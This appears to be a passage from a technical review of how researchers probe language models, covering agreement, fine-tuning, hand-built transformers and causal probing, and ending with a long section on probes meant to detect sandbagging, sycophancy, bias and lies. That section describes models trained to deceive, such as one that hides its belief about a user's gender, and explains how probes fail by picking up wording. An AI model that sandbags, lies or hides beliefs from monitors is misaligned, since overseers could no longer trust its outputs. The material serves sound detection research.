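| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa) | 99 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 94 |

The last column shows results for phrases like "day upon day". None of the scored phrases appeared in the 100-million-word model's training text, so the model could not have memorized them and had evidently learned that the two nouns should match. But it could hardly tell figurative uses of idioms from literal ones, a distinction that probably requires exposure to each idiom.

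Another model trained on 100 million words gave "let" and "alone" probabilities of only about 9%, and the repeated noun less than 1%. A transformer can therefore learn these constructions from a child-sized corpus, but not every transformer trained on that much text does.

The models did worse on "much less" than on "let alone", which is odd because "much less" appears more often in the training text of the 100-million-word GPT-BERT (765 times, compared with 439). Rozner and colleagues estimate that only about 100 of those 765 are the relevant construction and the rest are ordinary comparisons, such as "John worked much less than Mary". This could well explain the difference, but they tested finished models and didn't edit the training text. Deleting the ordinary comparisons and training again would test the explanation.

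The match with children is also limited to the size of the corpus. Rozner and colleagues note that the kind of language differs, and models usually train on the same text many times. Misra and Mahowald allowed up to 20 passes, so a model could process two billion words while training on a corpus of 100 million.

### What a little extra training shows

Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a small set of chosen examples, takes much less computation than training from scratch. But the model starts with what it has already learned, so a fine-tuning experiment tests something different from training a new model on an edited corpus.

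Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used it to investigate why models fail difficult tests. They took models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuned them on a few examples from a test they had failed, and measured accuracy on both the original and the difficult test. They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model now does well on both tests, which suggests that its original training data lacked variety.
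2. Neither score changes, which they take as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model.
3. The original score falls, which suggests that the two sets of data conflict in some way.

One test added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This doesn't change the right answer, but the models had learned to associate "not" with contradiction. Training one model on 100 of the altered examples closed more than 90% of the gap in accuracy between the original and altered tests, without reducing its accuracy on the original. The model overcame the problem easily, but it could have done so by learning to ignore the added words, without understanding negation any better.

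A test of numerical reasoning is a clearer warning. The same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of the test correctly. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the answer "neutral". The model had probably learned rules like this instead of arithmetic.

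Their reading of the second outcome is too strong. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples didn't help with spelling errors, but more examples or different training settings might.

The same problems would arise with agreement. If fine-tuning on 100 sentences with attractors raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 95%, the model might already have had the ability and needed only to learn what the task was. It might instead have acquired the ability from the new examples, or learned a shortcut that works on them. Training an untrained network on the same sentences would show how much a network can learn from the examples alone. Fine-tuning the original model on an artificial rule, such as agreement with the third word, would show how quickly it learns arbitrary patterns. If it learned real agreement much faster, its earlier training must have prepared it in some way, but it might not have used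 the rule before fine-tuning.

Earlier training can affect which rule a model learns. In a talk, Warstadt (2023) summarised experiments that used examples consistent with both a surface rule and a grammatical one. Models trained from scratch usually learned the surface rule, while pretrained models fine-tuned on such examples usually learned the grammatical one. But the pretraining text contained some direct evidence for the grammatical rule, so Warstadt designed an experiment with 48 versions of RoBERTa, trained from scratch on between one million and one billion words, with that evidence either removed or left in. This combines the two methods, because editing the corpus controls what the model can learn before fine-tuning.

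Fine-tuning a model instead of changing its original training saves compute but is riskier. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning makes models seem more likely to leak their training data than they are. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, whereas an example may appear only once in the original training, and its effect may fade as training continues.

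### Setting the weights by hand

When a trained network fails at a task, its architecture may be unable to carry it out, or training may have missed a solution that exists. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by setting the weights by hand.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to nested brackets, which resemble clauses inside other clauses. Hahn had already proved that one kind of transformer cannot recognise correctly nested brackets when the depth is unlimited. Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can do the task for any fixed maximum depth. A limit is reasonable for language because people rarely nest clauses in the middle of a sentence more than three deep.

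One of their networks needs only two layers. After reading part of a string, it finds which closing bracket could come next:

1. In the first layer, attention averages over all the brackets so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. After i brackets, the average is d/i, where d is the number still open.
2. The layer then turns this into a vector u that points in the direction (D + 2 − d, d). Dividing both numbers by i wouldn't change the direction, so rescaling the vector to length one removes i. Every depth now has its own direction.
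3. In the second layer, attention looks for the latest opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. That bracket must still be open.
4. The final step reads the type of this bracket and allows the matching closing one. It also allows a new opening bracket if d is less than D.

For step 3, the attention score from position i to an earlier or equal position j is:

score = 20D²(uᵢ · uⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

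Here n is the length of the whole string, and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. Suppose that D is 3 and the network has read "([]" in the string "([])". These are the scores from the third position, leaving out the marker for the start of the string:

| Bracket | Depth | Direction of u | Match in depth | Position | Opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | (4, 1) | 180.00 | 0.25 | 2 | 182.25 |
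| [ | 2 | (3, 2) | 169.51 | 0.50 | 2 | 172.01 |
| ] | 1 | (4, 1) | 180.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 180.75 |

The round bracket scores highest, so the network correctly allows ")". The numbers in the formula guarantee the correct result for every string within the depth limit. A difference in depth lowers the score by more than 2 points, and a closing bracket doesn't receive the 2 points that an opening bracket does, while position adds at most 1. Position therefore determines the choice only between opening brackets at the same depth.

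The proof shows what this architecture can represent, but not whether training can find such a solution. Yao and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Networks with at least two layers were almost perfect on new strings of similar length. On strings of up to 1,400 tokens, they stayed that accurate only when they encoded each position as a single steadily rising number, as in the proof. Accuracy fell with two standard ways of encoding position.

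Even the successful networks may not have learned the hand-built method. The trained bracket models discussed earlier also attended to the matching open bracket, but it remained unclear how they used depth. A construction gives researchers only a specific hypothesis to test in a trained network.

Proofs can also show that something is impossible, which failed experiments cannot do. Hahn's result covers every setting of the weights in the kind of network he studied. Yao and colleagues proved that such a network needs to store its numbers more precisely as strings get longer, even with only two levels of nesting. These results hold only under their assumptions, but they can support claims about what a network can't do or must have.

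### From a parsing algorithm to a probe

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) connects hand-built networks with probing. It uses text from a probabilistic grammar, which assigns a probability to each rule for building a phrase. For such text, the inside-outside algorithm can compute how likely each grammatical category is for a hidden word by adding up the probabilities of all the trees that fit the other words.

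The probability of a particular hidden word w then follows:

P(w | other words) = Σ_A P(w | category A) × P(A | other words)

Suppose the algorithm gives a plural verb a probability of 0.9 and a singular verb 0.1 in "The keys to the cabinet ___ here". If "are" makes up 30% of plural verbs in the grammar, its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If "is" makes up 40% of singular verbs, its probability is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Because the algorithm computes the category probabilities exactly, no other method can predict hidden words better on average in text that the grammar generated.

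The paper combines this proof with probes of trained models and a hand-built transformer, which shows that a transformer can approximate the algorithm. The proof explains why training to fill in hidden words might favour the algorithm. Together, the proof and the construction also make it possible to probe for the intermediate probabilities the algorithm would compute, which are a better target than a tree drawn by a linguist.

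But a model doesn't need this algorithm to predict perfectly, because a different calculation could give the same answers. Natural text also doesn't come from a grammar of this kind, so the proof doesn't show that parsing is the best way to predict English.

### Comparing the real world with an altered one

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tried to justify probing with a causal model of the training text, a description of which variables produce which others. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on a million short programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The training text included the starting and final grids and the six to ten actions between them, but not the intermediate grids. They asked whether the model had learned to track the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

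An ordinary probe can't show whether the language model computes the robot's position, because the probe could learn to compute it if the activations preserve the starting grid and the actions. Jin and Rinard therefore defined a second world in which the effects of "move", "turn left" and "turn right" are swapped. Using the same language model, they trained one probe to predict the robot's true states and another to predict the states it would have reached in the second world. If the probes were doing all the computation, they should predict both sets of states equally well. If the probe for the true states does better, the model must have done some of the computation.

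Let A(X, Y) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from world X and the probe's labels come from world Y. R is the real world and R′ the altered one. The model's contribution is the accuracy that would be lost if it had learned from the altered world:

A(R, R) − A(R′, R)

Measuring this requires a second language model. Jin and Rinard replace it with a difference that requires only a second probe:

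A(R, R) − A(R, R′)

This is safe if A(R, R′) is at least as large as A(R′, R), because the second difference then can't be larger than the first. If the second difference is above zero, the model's contribution is too. They also require A(R′, R′) to be at least as large as A(R, R), so that the result still holds when the two worlds are exchanged. In the robot example, the worlds differ only in which command has which effect, so both conditions should hold.

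The approximate results for the two nonlinear probes show why the comparison matters:

| States tested | Accuracy, smaller / larger probe | Lead over altered world, smaller / larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | 48% / 51% | 12 / 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | 52% / 58% | 4 / 7 points |

The model had been trained on final states that came only after six to ten actions. The probes were more accurate on the other states, but much less of that accuracy could be traced to what the model had learned. By the end of training, the lead was above zero in every test, which is good evidence that the model encodes something about states it was never shown. It isn't evidence that the model uses or needs this information to write programs.

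The method is hard to apply to grammar. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb, and conclude that properties like part of speech may have no suitable altered world. Agreement looks more promising, since we can easily imagine an English in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. But unlike the robot worlds, the two versions of English aren't mirror images, and one might be easier to probe. To check the conditions, researchers would have to train a model on each version, which the method was meant to avoid.

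## Probes for deception, bias and other properties beyond grammar

English speakers agree that "The keys to the cabinet is" contains a mistake, so researchers can label it ungrammatical without knowing anything about the model. Deception is harder to label. If a model outputs "The sky is green", whether it is lying depends on what it believes, and perhaps on what it is trying to achieve.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead. A model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions within a fiction. A prompt can change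 what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier ones may match its current belief. A probe trained on such examples could match the labels perfectly without detecting deception.

### Explaining a behaviour or warning of it

To explain why a model gave a deceptive answer, researchers need a probe that finds something the model uses. If they only want a warning, the probe can detect a correlate of the behaviour, even one that doesn't cause it, provided that the correlation holds in new conditions.

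Suppose that a model sometimes sandbags, which means that it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It decides whether to sandbag at the last word of the question, and the decision leaves a trace in the activation at the full stop that ends its answer. A probe at the full stop gives six responses these invented scores:

| Responses | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Sandbagged | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 |
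| Honest | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |

The usual measure for such probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like the AUC used for grammaticality, which is the same measure, it is the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Of the nine possible pairs of a sandbagged and an honest response, only one is in the wrong order, with 0.4 for the sandbagged response and 0.5 for the honest one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair incorrectly.

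This probe can't explain the sandbagging. Erasing the trace at the full stop would change none of the six answers, because the model has already written them. The probe can still give a useful warning if the decision to sandbag leaves the same trace on new questions. A probe that detected a phrase in the prompt instead, such as "high scorers will be retrained", might have the same AUROC on these six responses but fail when the model sandbagged for some other reason.

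The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed shows a milder version of this gap. Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed few of the model's answers but shifted the probe's score by 24%. Removing the features that also influenced the model shifted the score by 5%.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. For that, the detector must respond to more than a correlate of lying, though it isn't necessary to prove that the belief caused the model's answer.

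### Whether a probe detects the behaviour or the wording

A system prompt that tells a model to underperform contains words about underperforming, and a probe may be detecting those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with linear probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38.

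They also trained models to behave in these ways without putting the behaviour into words. On these models, the sandbagging probes scored 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The bias probes scored 0.58, compared with 0.74, and so lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

The probes therefore relied heavily on wording. The models may still have had an internal state corresponding to sandbagging that the probes missed, because training a probe favours whatever separates the labels most easily, and explicit wording does that well. A model trained to sandbag may also do it differently from one that follows an instruction. For detection, the loss is serious whatever its cause, because probes are mainly useful for catching what someone reading the transcript would miss.

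Control tasks, which test for memorization, wouldn't expose this problem, because these probes learned a real regularity that happened to be the wrong one.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes that detect malicious requests fell even further, from 1.0 to below 0.10, when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe that had lost its information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked more than 90% of pairs of malicious and benign prompts the wrong way round, so the edited prompts must still have differed in some way that affected it. The result is good evidence that these probes didn't track intent, but it doesn't measure how much information about intent the activations contain.

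Prompt format can also confound a probe. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models encode whether they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format and genre of prompts separately and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. They failed on free-form prompts, whatever their linguistic style.

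A classifier that sees only the text is a useful baseline for a probe. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* used 903 artificial prompts about high-stakes decisions. Some mentioned a person's demographic group as an incidental detail, and others subtly presented it as relevant to the decision. Probes distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.93 on prompts from a different generator, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that knew which words each prompt contained but not their order. Vocabulary alone could therefore account for most of the probes' success. The rest might reflect the model's understanding of the framing, or just phrases and word order.

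### Truth probes in new conditions

Some probes work well outside their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four. Except for the ethical statements, the labels are about as certain as those in grammar, because a statement like "A triangle has three sides" is true regardless of the model's internal state.

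The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model changed its answer to a science or maths question to match the opinion of a user who claimed to be an expert. But a single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. One direction alone was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the kind of example. The activations therefore contain a general signal that probes trained on one type of truth don't find.

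The sycophancy labels are less certain than the others. A user's doctorate in mathematics is a good reason to reconsider an answer. If the model's belief changed along with its answer, the new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe would have been right not to flag it.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding each one to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened the model's preference for the right answer by 0.05 on average, measured as a difference in log probability. The general direction weakened it by 0.07. All the effects were small, since a change of 0.05 makes the right answer only about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but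 not for controlling it, although the general direction changed the model's preference about as much as the specific ones did.

Negating a statement can make a truth probe fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they consistently classed true statements as false and false ones as true. They may have been detecting whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

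When a probe judges a model's own answers, their style can give it a clue, since right answers may tend to be shorter, for example. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such clues. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was the correct verdict:

| Answer | Added word | Label |
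|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Agree |
| Right | False | Disagree |
| Wrong | True | Disagree |
| Wrong | False | Agree |

When all four cases are equally common, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself. In three small models, multilayer probes trained on one set of trivia questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. They outperformed probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of the six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also differed in which tokens their activations came from.

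The balanced labels don't rule out every clue from style. Suppose 70% of the answers are either short and right or long and wrong. A probe could predict "agree" for short answers followed by "True" and long ones followed by "False", and "disagree" for the rest. It would be correct 70% of the time without any information about the facts. A linear probe can't combine an answer's length with the word that follows it in this way by itself, but a multilayer probe can. The probes' success on new questions is better evidence that they detect more than style, as are the scores of 0.63 to 0.70 that one kind of linear probe still achieved on the second set.

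Bhandari and colleagues found that multilayer probes usually did better, and conclude that a single direction misses part of the information about correctness. Their labels suggest another explanation, because they depend on whether an answer and a verdict agree. Working that out takes a nonlinear step, which a multilayer probe can perform itself if the model hasn't.

### Deception probes in new conditions

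A deception probe may fail in a new setting even when the model's activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's responses in deceptive roleplay. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging. They also trained new probes on each test, using only the 100 directions along which the roleplay activations varied most. These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations clearly separated honest from deceptive responses in all three settings, but the roleplay probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over.

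To improve the roleplay probe, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 rated highest and retrained the probe on those alone. This raised the weaker insider-trading score from 0.71 to 0.88, but the sandbagging score only from 0.61 to 0.66. They didn't test whether the model uses these directions by changing its activations, so the improvement is evidence only about detection.

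Cooney and colleagues report more discouraging results. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models to reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

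The table compares lies that the researchers prompted with lies from these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag. Both detectors are probes. One uses activations from the response, and the other uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked afterward whether it lied.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
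|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| On the follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the trained models, the response probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four. But when Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe was barely better than guessing at detecting lies. AUROC measures the ranking and doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice.

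The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers prompted a model to keep the secret about gender instead of training it to do so, the follow-up probe worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The response probe remained near chance, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, much higher than either probe. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

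### Demographic information with little effect

Models can also encode facts about people that hardly affect what they write. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) distinguishes how large language models represent demographic attributes from the causal effect of those representations. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured both in Mistral 7B, using 169 groups such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. It compared the distances between groups in the model's activations with the differences in their answers to real opinion surveys. The correlation reached 0.63 at the best locations, after a correction for having searched more than a thousand.

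Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt, and the model's predicted survey answers changed by less than 2% of its prediction error. This behavioural test limits how much *any* encoding of identity can matter for these answers, because changing the prompt changes all the encodings at once. Copying activations between prompts revealed a causal effect for one pair of attributes, but that pair was among those for which the activations matched the surveys least well.

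A probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did, but it recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any particular question. Robbani had trained the probe on real survey answers from other groups, so it may have come closer mainly by learning what people typically say, rather than by detecting information that the model encodes but doesn't express in its answers.

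The same kind of information can matter more in other tasks. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that models infer users' demographics from clues such as names and occupations, and that these inferences affect the careers the models recommend. A finding that an attribute has little influence therefore applies only to the task tested.

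Even when a model is biased, a probe for demographic attributes may be a poor indicator of that bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) used ablation to reduce a model's bias while leaving its ability to recognise demographics intact. A probe that detected only demographics could therefore score as highly after the bias had fallen as before.
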